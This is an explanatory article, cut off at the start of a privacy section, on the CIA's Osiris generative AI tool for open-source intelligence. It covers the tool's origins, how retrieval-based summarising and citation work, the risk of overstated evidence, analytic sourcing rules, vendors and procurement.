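# Osiris, the CIA's generative AI assistant for open-source intelligence

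## What Osiris is and how it became public

Osiris is a generative AI assistant that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built for analysts in the country's 18 intelligence agencies. These agencies, together called the "intelligence community", include the CIA itself, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and parts of the FBI and the military. Osiris summarizes unclassified material that is public or for sale, and analysts can ask its chatbot further questions. It was built by the CIA's Open Source Enterprise (OSE), which collects, translates and distributes foreign news and other open material, and is unrelated to other software of the same name. Shortly before its launch, Martin and Manson (2023), in *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China*, reported for Bloomberg that policymakers and the public would not be allowed to use it. Bajak (2024),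 in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported for the Associated Press that thousands of analysts were using Osiris by May 2024.

Almost everything publicly known about Osiris comes from current and former CIA officials, mostly from three of them. Randy Nixon, a former military analyst, directed OSE when it built the tool. He has since left the agency for Janes, a company that sells defence intelligence, as Janes (2025) announced that September. Nand Mulchandani, a former Silicon Valley chief executive, became the CIA's first chief technology officer in 2022. Jennifer Ewbank was the agency's deputy director for digital innovation from 2019 to early 2024, and her directorate included OSE. All three oversaw the project or the part of the agency it came from, so they were well placed to know the tool but also had reason to speak well of it.

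### What counts as open source

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that answers a particular intelligence need, according to the official OSINT strategy for 2024 to 2026, which Pulju (2024) quotes in the CIA's own journal, in *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence*. In Janes' podcast episode *Optimising OSINT for the Intelligence Community* (2023), Nixon described it more roughly as anything out in the open that the agencies can collect or buy. "Open source" here refers to where the information comes from and has nothing to do with open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Mulchandani used the term in both senses in consecutive answers to Bajak (2024), in *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, first for a class of AI models and then for the analysts who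 read foreign media.

Open-source material includes foreign radio bulletins and social media posts. At a CIA roundtable in June 2024, Nixon complained that people forget radio counts, and said that much of the most useful public material still comes from print and broadcasting. Emily Harding, a former CIA and Senate official, told the same meeting that the platform X had carried early signs of the US raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

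The official term also covers data that companies sell, such as mobile-phone locations. US agencies call this "commercially available information", and according to Martin and Manson they count it as open source even when only governments can buy it. In ordinary usage, data that the public cannot look up would not be open source. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 agencies, has raised concerns about agencies' purchases of commercially available information. Bajak says Osiris runs partly on such data but does not list any datasets.

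Ewbank's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes Osiris as using a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on very large amounts of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction a little better. After enough rounds, the model can write a reply to a request, one fragment at a time, and condense a long document that a user gives it. Each fragment is only a likely continuation of what came before, so the reply can be fluent but false, an error specialists call a hallucination. Mulchandani similarly told Bajak that generative AI systems work with probabilities and are not precise.

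### From foreign broadcasts to the Open Source Enterprise

Nixon traces OSE to 1941 and the wartime Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service (FBIS), six years before Congress created the CIA. FBIS staff read and translated foreign newspapers and monitored foreign radio. Television then "disrupted our entire world," Nixon told Janes, and social media, big data and commercial datasets each did so again.

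The service later changed "Intelligence" in its name to "Information", and in 2005 the Open Source Center succeeded it, to cover print, broadcast and online media. On 1 October 2015 the center became the Open Source Enterprise and moved into the CIA's new Directorate of Digital Innovation, according to the Federation of American Scientists post *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)*. On the CIA podcast *The Langley Files*, Juliane Gallina, Ewbank's successor, listed data science, cyber operations and software development among the directorate's other functions.

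For decades, FBIS and then the center offered public subscribers a fair number of their translations and analyses. The CIA ended the service in late 2013, mainly because of cost, it said, and added that much of the material was easy to find online. When Osiris appeared, the public had lacked regular access to the division's output for about ten years.

A CIA division serves all 18 agencies because the CIA director is also the "functional manager" for open-source intelligence, responsible for coordinating it across every agency that practises it. ODNI issued a separate directive on open source in 2006 and rescinded it in 2012, reasoning that its general directive on functional managers, number 113, already gave the CIA director enough authority. Nixon told Janes that the director held the same role for human intelligence, meaning information from people, and had delegated the daily work of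 the open-source role to him. In practice this meant chairing a committee with colleagues from ODNI and the Defense Intelligence Agency. *Open Source* (2023), an event summary from the intelligence trade association INSA, reports that he described the aim that October as shared data, methods, tools and training.

OSE had both the mandate and the means to deliver a shared tool. Nixon said it runs the common open-source technology for the whole intelligence community, including the data store the agencies use. Because this work is on unclassified systems, OSE could try out a company's product far faster than the classified side of the agency could. Nixon saw the division as a place to test new technology before the CIA moved it onto secret networks. He told the October audience that his main difficulty was getting information to law enforcement and other parts of government outside the 18 agencies,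 because they are not on CIA systems.

Whether the CIA should have this role at all is disputed. At the June 2024 roundtable, William Usher, a CIA veteran of 32 years, argued for a separate open-source agency, while Sam Gordy of Janes wanted private firms to do nearly all the work. Harding defended the existing arrangement with OSE in the lead, and wider use of Osiris was part of her case. Pulju notes that the organisers had asked the speakers to push their positions hard. Harding was therefore advocating a model of organisation, and her remarks are little evidence of how well the tool performs.

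### Why the CIA wanted it

The reason officials gave most often was that there is too much to read. In the June 2023 podcast, Nixon called volume OSE's greatest weakness because the division could deliver more than any analyst, operator or soldier could get through. He cited a figure he had read, 12.8 quintillion bytes of new data a day, and said most of it was garbage. He described the task as finding needles "in stacks of needles". Mulchandani said in May 2024 that no open-source analyst at the CIA could digest what the agency collects every day. Lakshmi Raman, who directs the CIA's AI work, said much the same about the world's news stories at a conference that June, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. She said the agency was using generative AI in its open-source work for the other agencies, though MeriTalk's report does not mention Osiris.

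The complaint is much older than the technology. Articles in the CIA's journal from 1958 and 1963 already counted the processing of vast amounts of data among the difficulties of open sources, Pulju notes. By 2023 there was software that could summarise text in bulk, and there may also have been less money. Nixon told the 2024 roundtable that open-source budgets had been declining while the information multiplied, although he conceded that some of the spending might sit under other headings. (On the podcast a year earlier he had been more relaxed, and thought resources adequate if one counted all the agencies together.)

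Nixon told Martin and Manson that with the new tool, collection could "continue to grow and grow", with cost as the only limit. If people must read what an agency gathers, their time roughly limits how much is worth gathering. Summarising software raises that limit, and by Nixon's account this was part of the tool's appeal, in addition to relieving tired readers.

Competition with China is the other stated reason for building Osiris, but it comes less directly from OSE. Martin and Manson put the rivalry in their headline and placed the tool within a wider government campaign to harness AI and compete with China, which wants to lead the field by 2030. None of the remarks they quote from Nixon mentions China. After leaving the agency, Ewbank made the argument in her own name, citing the same 2030 goal and warning that China was using AI to harvest Americans' personal data and to combine what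 its hackers collect. At the roundtable, Usher and Kristin Wood, another former CIA officer, said that China and Russia were far ahead of the United States in exploiting open sources. Competition clearly weighed on the people around the project, but there is better evidence that OSE built this particular tool to address the reading problem, because Nixon, who ran the division, repeatedly gave that reason.

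### How the tool became public

The CIA disclosed the facts gradually over about sixteen months. On the Janes podcast released on 8 June 2023, Nixon discussed large language models in general and said that using them to summarise large amounts of material was "our future". He did not mention a tool, but he said his division had just run its first class on how to question language models. OSE was therefore teaching people to use them more than three months before the CIA announced anything.

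The announcement came through Bloomberg on 26 September 2023, when Martin and Manson reported that OSE would "soon" give the intelligence agencies a ChatGPT-style tool, which their report did not name. They said users would be able to see the original source of what they were reading, and that a chat function would also give sources with its answers. Nixon said the agency closely followed US privacy laws. The CIA did not say which model the tool would use or how it would keep information from leaking onto the open internet.

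Four days later, on 30 September, the national-security news outlet The Cipher Brief posted a briefing by Nixon on its podcast, *State Secrets* (2023). The episode description mentions a new tool that the CIA had "just launched" to help analysts navigate open-source material, but does not date the recording or the launch. Pulju later wrote that Osiris reached "initial operational capability", the official term for a first version in working use, in 2023. A launch around the end of September is consistent with both accounts. It is also consistent with Nixon's prediction on 13 October, reported by INSA, that people would look back on the end of the 2023 fiscal year and the start of the next on 1 October as a turning point for OSINT.

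The name was in print by May 2024, in two Associated Press pieces. In an interview published on 20 May, Bajak asked whether "the open-source AI, called Osiris" was the CIA's only large-scale use of a language model. Mulchandani did not dispute the name. He replied that it was the only such use the agency had disclosed, and called it "an absolute home run". According to the interview's introduction, thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies used the tool. The longer story of 23 May repeated that figure and added that Osiris produces annotated summaries and draws on models from several commercial providers, which Mulchandani would not name.

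Bajak also reported that American intelligence had used generative AI before Osiris. In 2019, the Defense Intelligence Agency coordinated an operation against Chinese fentanyl trafficking, and a contractor called Rhombus Power used the technology to write evidence summaries for it. Osiris stood out because officials were willing to talk about it, when most such work was secret.

In September 2024, Pulju, who directs the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, confirmed Osiris's existence in a footnote to an article published by the agency. The footnote describes Osiris as an OSE tool that applies generative AI to a wide range of open-source material and is available across the intelligence community. The article carries the usual notice that its statements are the author's and do not imply government endorsement. A month later, in a paper for the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation,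 Ewbank confirmed that OSE had developed the system. She also specified, as earlier accounts had not, that Osiris helps specialists make sense of the material but does not produce "analytic products", the finished assessments that analysts write and stand behind.

The CIA later acknowledged other generative AI tools besides Osiris. In April 2025 The Washington Times (2025), covering a talk by Raman, reported that the agency had also put such tools on its top-secret systems. In November 2026 the CIA and ODNI discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open-source intelligence. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, does not name the system.

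## How Osiris summarises and answers questions

The CIA has not published Osiris's design, but officials Nixon, Mulchandani and Ewbank each described parts of it in interviews and short papers in 2023 and 2024. Together, their remarks suggest that software translates and sorts foreign material, a language model summarises it, and analysts then put questions to a chatbot. The real system may divide the work differently.

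### From foreign broadcast to summary

In June 2023 Nixon told Janes that OSE collects millions of documents and thousands of hours of video. He said the documents arrive "every second", which is presumably an exaggeration. Much of this material is speech in foreign languages, so software has to transcribe it and translate it into English before most analysts can use it.

Ewbank lists transcription and translation among the jobs the CIA gives to AI, and calls Osiris the most vivid demonstration of them. She also describes the material that Osiris summarises as "itself the result of AI-powered workflows", which suggests that other programs translate it first. Mulchandani similarly told Bajak that the CIA processes foreign-language content, including video, with AI tools other than large language models. If that is how Osiris gets its material, its summaries are based on another program's English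 text, including any mistakes in it.

Nixon said machine translation "works great on some languages, it works okay on some others", and that users have to know which are which. OSE would still send out a machine's first draft from a very hard language, but it was teaching its linguists to check such drafts because one wrong word can change the entire meaning. Nixon was describing the division's work in general, some months before Osiris appeared. He did not say what share of the drafts linguists check, though given the volumes he cited, they can hardly check them all.

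The next step is triage, which means sorting material so that people look first at what is most likely to matter. Nixon told Martin and Manson that with the new tool, machines would be "pushing you the right information", and could also summarise items automatically and "group things together". Software therefore makes part of the decision about what to look for, which the analyst makes in an ordinary search. No official has explained how Osiris ranks or groups what it finds.

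The language model then produces what Bajak calls "annotated summaries". Nobody has explained what the annotations are, but they probably include the links to original sources that Nixon promised. Ewbank adds that the system builds on "curated data" and guidance from subject experts, so OSE's staff evidently choose at least some of the material that goes in.

Finally, the analyst can ask the chatbot for more detail and, by Nixon's account, get sourced answers. The class that OSE ran in 2023 taught staff that they might need to ask a language model a series of questions to get the right answer. Ewbank also suggests using the chatbot to question assumptions or explore alternative scenarios. Documents can answer a question about what a newspaper reported, but if the analyst asks what a government would do after losing an ally, documents can support only the facts the scenario starts from.

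### How chatbots find and cite documents

A language model on its own has no documents to link to, so if a user asks for references, it produces text that looks like references. Developers usually address this with "retrieval-augmented generation", in which software first looks up relevant documents and the model then writes its answer from them. The CIA has not said whether Osiris works this way, although the method is meant to produce sourced answers like those Nixon described.

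Typically, software first cuts every document into passages of a few paragraphs. An "embedding model" converts each passage into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings, so a report that dockers have walked out gets a list similar to that of a report about a port strike, even if the two share hardly any words.

The same model also converts the user's question into a list of numbers. The software ranks the passages by how close their lists are to the question's list. A common measure treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many systems also match keywords, which helps when the question includes a name.

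The software numbers the best passages and puts them into the model's prompt with the question. It adds an instruction to answer only from those passages and to give a passage number after each claim. After the model writes its reply, the software turns the passage numbers into links.

This gives the model real documents to cite, but the model receives only the passages that the search selected, and a reader of the answer cannot tell what the search missed. The model also predicts passage numbers the same way it predicts words, so it can cite a real document for a sentence that the document does not support. Some developers add software that compares each sentence with the passage it cites.

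### Real citations and overstated evidence

An answer can cite a document that doesn't support its claim, or one that supports the claim but is false. A simple program can confirm that a link opens a real document, but a person or another model has to read both the claim and the document to find out whether one supports the other. Checking whether the document is true requires information from outside it, such as who told the reporter and whether that person was in a position to know.

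In an invented example, an analyst asks a chatbot like Osiris whether a foreign government is about to close a port to foreign ships, and the software retrieves 40 articles. Thirty reprint a single wire story in which an unnamed port official says the closure will begin next week. In another, a local newspaper reporter wrote that the transport ministry had "discussed" a closure, but the translation software mistranslated the verb as "decided". The remaining nine cover ordinary port business, and two of them mention that shipping agents are still taking bookings for the following month.

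The chatbot replies that 31 outlets report the coming closure and that the transport ministry has decided on it. It attaches 31 links.

The evidence amounts to one unnamed official and one ministry discussion, but spot checks would probably not reveal this. All 31 links open real articles. Thirty are reprints that match the sentence about the closure, and the other is the local article, which in its English version matches the part about the ministry. An analyst who opens three links at random has a 90% chance of seeing only reprints, and may well become more confident in the answer. Someone who knows the language would have to read the original local article to catch the mistranslation. The answer leaves out the two articles about bookings, which point the other way, so it has no links to them.

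Nor do the links help with the question of truth. The official may have been wrong, or may have planted the story.

Grouping articles could make this better or worse, and Nixon did not say whether he meant grouping by origin or by topic. If the software grouped them by origin, it would treat the thirty reprints as one report, and the analyst would see at once how thin the evidence was. Grouping by topic would put the reprints and the local article together, making the evidence look stronger than it was.

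### Working aid or analytic product

Ewbank emphasized that Osiris "does not produce analytic products". This matters because finished assessments must meet strict rules that do not apply to an analyst's working notes.

Two ODNI directives contain the main rules. One of them, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), sets out the analytic standards. ODNI established these standards in 2007, and its director approved revised versions in 2015 and June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. *ICD 203* requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, explain how uncertain their main judgments are, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions.

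Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires sourcing information in every version of a covered product that an agency distributes, with limited exceptions. Analysts provide this through numbered citations, "source descriptors" for individual sources, and "source summary statements" about the sources as a whole. *Show Your Work*, an explainer by pangearesearch, notes that a judgment that depends on a source needs a citation even if the analyst quotes nothing from it. It also points out that forty footnotes are no more useful than none if the reader cannot tell which sources drove the analysis. Under the directive, analysts should avoid "exhaustive source listings".

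In December 2024 ODNI added a standard, ICS 206-01, on how to cite open-source material. Jason Barrett, the official in charge of open-source intelligence at ODNI, called it the first of several necessary updates, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* explains that the requirements depend on the type of document. A full assessment needs citations and a description of each source's quality. A curated report, such as a daily media summary, has to identify its sources but can describe their quality in less detail.

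Suppose the analyst in the invented example pastes the chatbot's answer into an assessment. On screen, the answer was much like a media summary with links, but in the assessment it supports a judgment, so the full rules apply. The analyst has to describe the sources, and "31 outlets" is a misleading description of one unnamed official whose words thirty newspapers reprinted. Copying all 31 links into the endnotes would not fix that. The analyst would have to open the articles, notice that they share an origin and get someone to check the translation, which is much of the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

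Ewbank's statement is therefore accurate about what Osiris produces, but the analyst determines how a summary is used. A summary is a working aid if the analyst checks it, but otherwise the software has in effect written part of an assessment that carries the analyst's authority. No official has described any feature of Osiris that would stop someone from pasting its text. A summary can also shape an assessment even if nobody copies it, since an analyst who never learns of the shipping agents' bookings may reach a different conclusion.

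Citing the chatbot would be a poor substitute for citing the articles, because a reader could not reliably check the reference. Language models usually choose partly at random among likely continuations, so the same question can get a different answer the next day. In 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that analysts were experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*.

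### The "drunk friend" and its critics

Mulchandani is known for saying that people should treat generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend". He meant this partly as a compliment. He told Bajak in May 2024 that a hallucinating model can resemble a friend at a bar whose odd remark sets off a new line of thought. He would not yet use such systems to design an aeroplane, where "close enough" does not work. He also warned that they can be biased and too narrow, which he called the "rabbit hole" problem.

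His model for using them was a co-pilot that helps with brainstorming and productivity, while the human analyst "has primacy". He said "our tradecraft has not changed" and that analysts must be able to explain with full certainty which data they cite and how they reached their conclusions.

The comparison suits brainstorming better than it suits Osiris's main job. In the same interview, Mulchandani named summarisation as the CIA's primary use for language models, and an invented fact in a summary has no creative value. He also said that people weigh the importance of incoming information and that the CIA does not have machines replicate any of that. But software that selects which articles reach an analyst, and which details stay in a summary, already does some of this weighing. The co-pilot model is most convincing when the analyst knows the subject well enough to notice what the software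 left out.

Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, made the sceptical case in the CIA's own journal in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wrote that instant summaries save time but "can also be full of lies". He called a language model a "voluble calculator" that will supply a citation if its training text suggests one should exist, whether or not the source is real. He mentioned a lawyer who asked a chatbot for a brief and received made-up legal precedents.

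Brown had two further objections that better citations would not answer. The first is that intelligence sources often lie. He compared analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which an opponent steals pieces and slips in others from a different puzzle, and he expected AI-generated content to make deception easier. In the port example, a hostile government could plant the wire story and let thirty newspapers spread it. The second is that the important questions are often about what a few foreign leaders intend, which may not be written down anywhere. This objection applies much more to asking a model for judgments than to asking it what the foreign press printed that morning.

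Brown accepted AI for routine updates and summaries, as long as people check the work, and he quoted with approval Nixon's remark that "AI is a starting point". Brown and Mulchandani therefore agree on more than their language suggests, since both want a human to verify what the machine produces. They disagree about whether people will keep checking once the machine is usually right. Brown cited an experiment by the Harvard researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool grew careless and let it take over. Recruiters lack an intelligence analyst's training in handling sources, but the experiment shows that a better tool can lead to worse checking.

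Linda Weissgold, who ran the CIA's analysis until she retired in 2023, was more concerned about explanation. She told Bajak that no president would accept being told "the black box just told me so". Links to sources partly meet this objection, because an analyst can show the president's staff the documents behind a claim, but they do not show why the software chose those documents or left others out. Weissgold still expected war-gaming to be the technology's "killer app".

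A team led by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI has since found that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in the month of Mulchandani's interview, fabricated 78 to 90% of its research citations, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). The team then built OpenScholar, which retrieves scientific papers and writes from them, and found that it cited sources as accurately as human experts. Brown was right about models of that period when they had to supply references themselves, but a system designed around retrieval can largely avoid inventing them.

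It is unclear how much of this applies to Osiris. Scientific papers include fewer reprints and less propaganda than the world's news, and OpenScholar's result concerns citations, not whether the cited papers are true. Neither the CIA nor anyone outside it appears to have published accuracy figures for Osiris. Mulchandani praised the tool but gave no error rate. At the June 2024 conference that MeriTalk covered, Raman said users must be able to check AI output for accuracy and must know that a machine produced it, but she did not say how often the output passes such checks.

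Debate within the agencies has since shifted to how AI affects analysts. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal in June 2026, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. A false sense of understanding can spread when analysts pass the assessments on to colleagues. *Emergent Intelligence*, published in the same journal in December 2025, is much more hopeful. It proposes that people and machines work together more closely, with collection, analysis and distribution happening at the same time. That would be faster, but it could leave less time for the slow checks that the port example needs, unless the agencies build them in.

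The CIA's leaders have mostly sided with the optimists. In April 2026 Ellis said that AI "coworkers" on the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment) and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he added, as quoted in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Drafting key judgments is much closer to writing an analytic product than any use Ewbank described for Osiris.

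Ellis also said that in 2025 the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human was involved, but Defense One's account of the speech doesn't mention this. Neither outlet connects the report with Osiris. The report may not have been an assessment, since intelligence agencies also use "report" for a write-up of newly collected information.

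*AI and Expertise*, another article from the CIA's journal, published under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. In its account, decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service because they cannot observe everything first-hand. On that view, an analyst who relies on a machine's summary delegates part of the job a second time, which helps to explain why checking matters so much. A president who doubts an assessment can ask the analyst for the reasoning, but if an analyst asked Osiris to explain a doubtful summary, the explanation would be more generated text, so reading the originals is better.

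## Who supplies the models and who uses the tool

The CIA has never named the companies whose language models Osiris uses. In May 2024 Mulchandani told Bajak that the tool ran on several models from various commercial providers. When Bajak asked for the providers' names, Mulchandani replied that he was not sure "naming the vendors is interesting right now".

He also said that the CIA was evaluating or using practically all the leading models, both commercial and open source (in the software sense), but he was describing the whole agency. He mentioned only commercial providers when discussing Osiris, which could still include open-source models because some companies release theirs openly.

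Other government contracts are not evidence of which companies supply the models for Osiris. On 7 May 2024, about two weeks before the interview appeared, Microsoft announced that it was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks. Osiris works with unclassified material and had already been running for months, and Bajak noted that the Microsoft product still needed accreditation for classified work. In late June, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) made two Claude 3 models available on a classified marketplace where intelligence agencies can try software before they buy it, according to Defense One's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI*. Nothing in that announcement connects the models with Osiris. OpenAI or Anthropic may well supply the tool through some other arrangement.

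### Why the CIA wanted several suppliers

Mulchandani said the CIA was "not tying our boat" to particular models or vendors because the models keep "leapfrogging one another with each new release". An agency that commits to one developer is left with a weaker model whenever a rival releases a better one.

A dispute in early 2026 gave the agency a second reason to use several vendors. Anthropic declined to ease its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its tools for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out its products, which Anthropic challenged in court. Government Executive reported that in April Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI, without naming Anthropic.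 He wanted more vendors to preserve the agency's freedom to operate. If Osiris was using an Anthropic model at the time, the order would have required OSE to replace it, which is easier in a tool that already runs on several models. No official has said whether this happened.

Mulchandani did not discuss the drawbacks of the approach. The most obvious one for any developer is the testing it requires. A model that summarises Russian newspapers well may do worse with Persian ones, and a new version can be better overall but worse at a particular task. A tool with four models, three tasks and ten languages has 120 combinations to test if every model might do every task, and a fifth model adds 30 more. Developers also have to recheck their instructions for each model, since wording that keeps one model close to its sources may not work on another.

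Replacing the embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers for searching, takes more work. Lists from different embedding models are not comparable, so the developers have to convert every stored passage again.

How much consistency a tool loses by using several models depends on how it divides the work among them. If one model writes all the summaries and another answers all the questions, analysts at least get the same model for the same job. But if the software sends similar questions to different models, two analysts may get different answers without knowing why. Users also learn a model's tendencies, for instance that it often drops dates from long summaries, and have to start again when the model changes. Mulchandani did not say how Osiris divides its work, so it is unclear how much of this its users notice.

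### Why an unclassified tool could move faster

On the Janes podcast in 2023, Nixon said that OSE could start working with companies "super rapidly" because it was not using the classified systems. He said that getting a product onto those systems takes a long time, and should, "because of the threat that that brings to us".

Security review causes part of the delay. Microsoft officials said accreditation for their top-secret service took 18 months, according to Defense One. That service is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to outside networks, so a supplier cannot simply give an agency access to its commercial website. Companies may also need security checks of their own, which Nixon said could take another 18 months.

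Software that works well outside the agency can also fail on classified documents for mundane reasons. Nixon gave the example of a tool that treats the standard markings on secret reports as part of their contents, so it lists "top secret" as the most common term and Washington or London as the location. The supplier's engineers then have to help the agency adapt it. Mulchandani said the CIA also keeps many datasets apart for legal as well as security reasons, so its developers cannot connect everything to one model.

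In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, John Ratcliffe (2026), the CIA's director since early 2025, said that before he took office the agency needed as long as 24 months on average to acquire a new technology for agency-wide use, and then at least nine more for a security assessment. On that timetable, a product that the CIA set out to buy when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would have been ready around August 2025, whereas Osiris was in use by the end of 2023. The comparison is rough, because OSE built Osiris itself while Ratcliffe was describing purchases, and he had reason to make the old system sound slow. But it fits Nixon's explanation of why a generative AI tool for all the agencies came from the open-source division first.

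Unclassified systems need protection too, as the breach that Starks reported in November 2026 shows.

### Digital Hammer

Before he took over OSE, Nixon spent a year running a CIA office called Digital Futures, which tried to change how the agency works with private companies. One result was Digital Hammer, a standing invitation for companies to propose solutions to problems that the CIA describes in unclassified terms. Over 300 companies had signed up by the time of the podcast, from start-ups with their first venture capital to large, established firms.

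Nixon illustrated the process with software that reads printed text in a particular language from images. The CIA publishes the problem, and companies have two weeks to send a white paper of three to five pages proposing a solution. He imagined 35 replies, and said that often three-quarters come from companies that have never worked with the CIA. The agency picks perhaps five companies to write full proposals within 30 days. About six weeks after publishing the problem, it can choose one to three companies, or however many it wants, and test their products in its laboratories. The tests then legally justify buying from the chosen company without another competition.

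The descriptions can be deliberately vague. The first was for automatic alerts across ten datasets on a commercial mapping system, which Nixon said was "not really what we're using" but close enough for companies to get the idea. Companies can also compete before they finish their security checks.

No source connects Osiris with Digital Hammer. That process would suit a tool that needs components such as translation or text recognition, but OSE could equally have bought its models through an ordinary contract or a cloud provider.

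Nixon said some companies avoid working with the CIA because it can lose them the trust of civilian customers, and because firms that start with Pentagon contracts often expect more money than the intelligence agencies can pay. Concern about losing that trust might also make a supplier of Osiris prefer to stay anonymous, although Mulchandani did not give that as his reason for withholding the names.

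### What "thousands of analysts" could mean

The only public figure for how many people use Osiris comes from Bajak's May 2024 articles, which say that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies "now use" it. He did not attribute the figure, which presumably came from the CIA. It could mean several things, though it would be an impressive number for a tool that was then about eight months old.

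Bajak's figure could include everyone with an Osiris account, even analysts who tried the chatbot once and never went back, although "use" suggests something more. It could also include only regular users. Bajak's sentence would fit 5,000 account holders of whom 800 log in each week, or 5,000 people who open Osiris every morning. The figure also doesn't show how the users are spread across the agencies, or what share of all analysts they make up. Most of them could be at the CIA, with a handful at each of the others.

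None of these counts would measure the effect on analysts' work. To measure that, the agencies would need to compare analysts with and without the tool and see whether those who have it cover more sources, finish sooner or miss fewer important events. No such comparison is public. Regular use would still be decent evidence that people find Osiris helpful, because analysts can often ignore software they dislike. Nixon said that when developers don't work closely with users, the result can be so far from what users wanted that they lose trust in it before anyone can fix it.

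Besides his "home run" verdict, Mulchandani said that summarisation had been a "game-changer" for insights into sentiment and global trends. He oversaw the project and gave no measurements, so both remarks are a manager's favourable opinion of his own programme. His statement that the CIA already had generative AI tools "in production", meaning in everyday use, is more credible. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an advisory group on AI and national security, had just given the intelligence services two years to move beyond pilot projects, and he said the CIA had beaten that timeline by a big margin.

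Later accounts add little about the number of users. In October 2024, Ewbank described the tool as one the CIA had "shared broadly" with other agencies, but gave no figure. In *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*, Harding called for wider use, which suggests she thought more people could be using it.

How well people use such a tool depends partly on training. Nixon did not say how many people attended OSE's 2023 class on questioning language models, or whether other agencies could send anyone. Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025) reports that Raman's office later helped set up an internal AI Learning Center and formed partnerships with universities. These programmes were for the CIA's own staff. No official has described any training for Osiris users in the other 17 agencies. Those users may know the tool's weaknesses less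 well than the people who built it.

### Osiris in 2025 and 2026

In an April 2025 talk covered by The Washington Times, Raman said that OSE had deployed a tool, available to the entire intelligence community, that helped analysts and officers benefit from commercially available information much faster than they could by hand. She was probably referring to Osiris, which fits the description, but the newspaper did not name the tool. The trade publication GovConWire named Osiris that year, but its account came from Ewbank's paper.

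As of early December 2026, there appears to be no later official statement that names Osiris, no newer user figure, no named supplier and no announced successor. Osiris may still be in daily use, or the CIA may have renamed it or absorbed it into something else.

Officials have said much more about the CIA's other AI projects than about Osiris, though these statements are not evidence of how Osiris is doing. *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders* (Nover, January 2025) describes a chatbot that lets analysts talk to simulated foreign presidents and prime ministers. Raman said in her April talk that officers were using generative AI on top-secret systems to summarise and search documents and to help analysts challenge their own assumptions. Her office had also built a central platform for deploying models. Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025,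 and that within a decade its officers would manage teams of AI agents.

They do suggest that the CIA wants AI inside the software its officers already use. Raman described this as a move from "democratization" to "commoditization", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*. She used the first term for giving data scientists and developers easy access to AI, and the second for making it always available so that officers can build it into their daily work. If that succeeds, analysts may have less need for a separate chatbot for open-source intelligence, although the built-in AI could also draw on OSE's material.

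The agency has also become more willing to take risks to move quickly. In May 2024 John Beieler, who led AI work at ODNI, told Bajak that the agencies did not want to deploy a model quickly and discover unexpected behaviour two or three years later. In June 2026 Ratcliffe told the AWS audience that no approach is free of risk and that the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". The two positions are compatible if the agency limits its experiments and notices mistakes early, but Ratcliffe did not say how it would decide which risks were smart.

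Ratcliffe's main changes concerned purchasing. The CIA (2026) had announced a new acquisition framework that February, with central vetting of vendors and faster authorisation of IT systems. By June, he said, the agency had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months and aimed to complete most purchases within six months. If classified systems can get new models that quickly, OSE will lose some of the head start that helped it launch Osiris.

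Ratcliffe also announced that the Directorate of Digital Innovation, which included OSE when Osiris appeared, had become the Directorate of Mission Systems and no longer had open-source duties. He did not say which part of the agency had taken them over, so it is unclear who now oversees Osiris.

Nixon had already left for Janes, where he became chief customer officer, responsible for relationships with defence, intelligence and government customers. While he directed OSE, he said on Janes's podcast that he had used the company's products throughout his career, and that "we love Intara", a Janes product. None of this shows that Janes supplies anything to Osiris, but he now has a commercial interest in open-source intelligence. That interest is relevant to his comments on the subject, including those he made in March 2026 at a University of Texas event, Intelligence Studies Project's *Intelligence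 and OSINT in the Age of AI* (2026).

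## Privacy, security and oversight

Data that agencies buy from companies raises many more privacy questions for Americans than foreign newspapers and broadcasts do, because the government would otherwise need a warrant to get some of that information.

### Location data without a warrant

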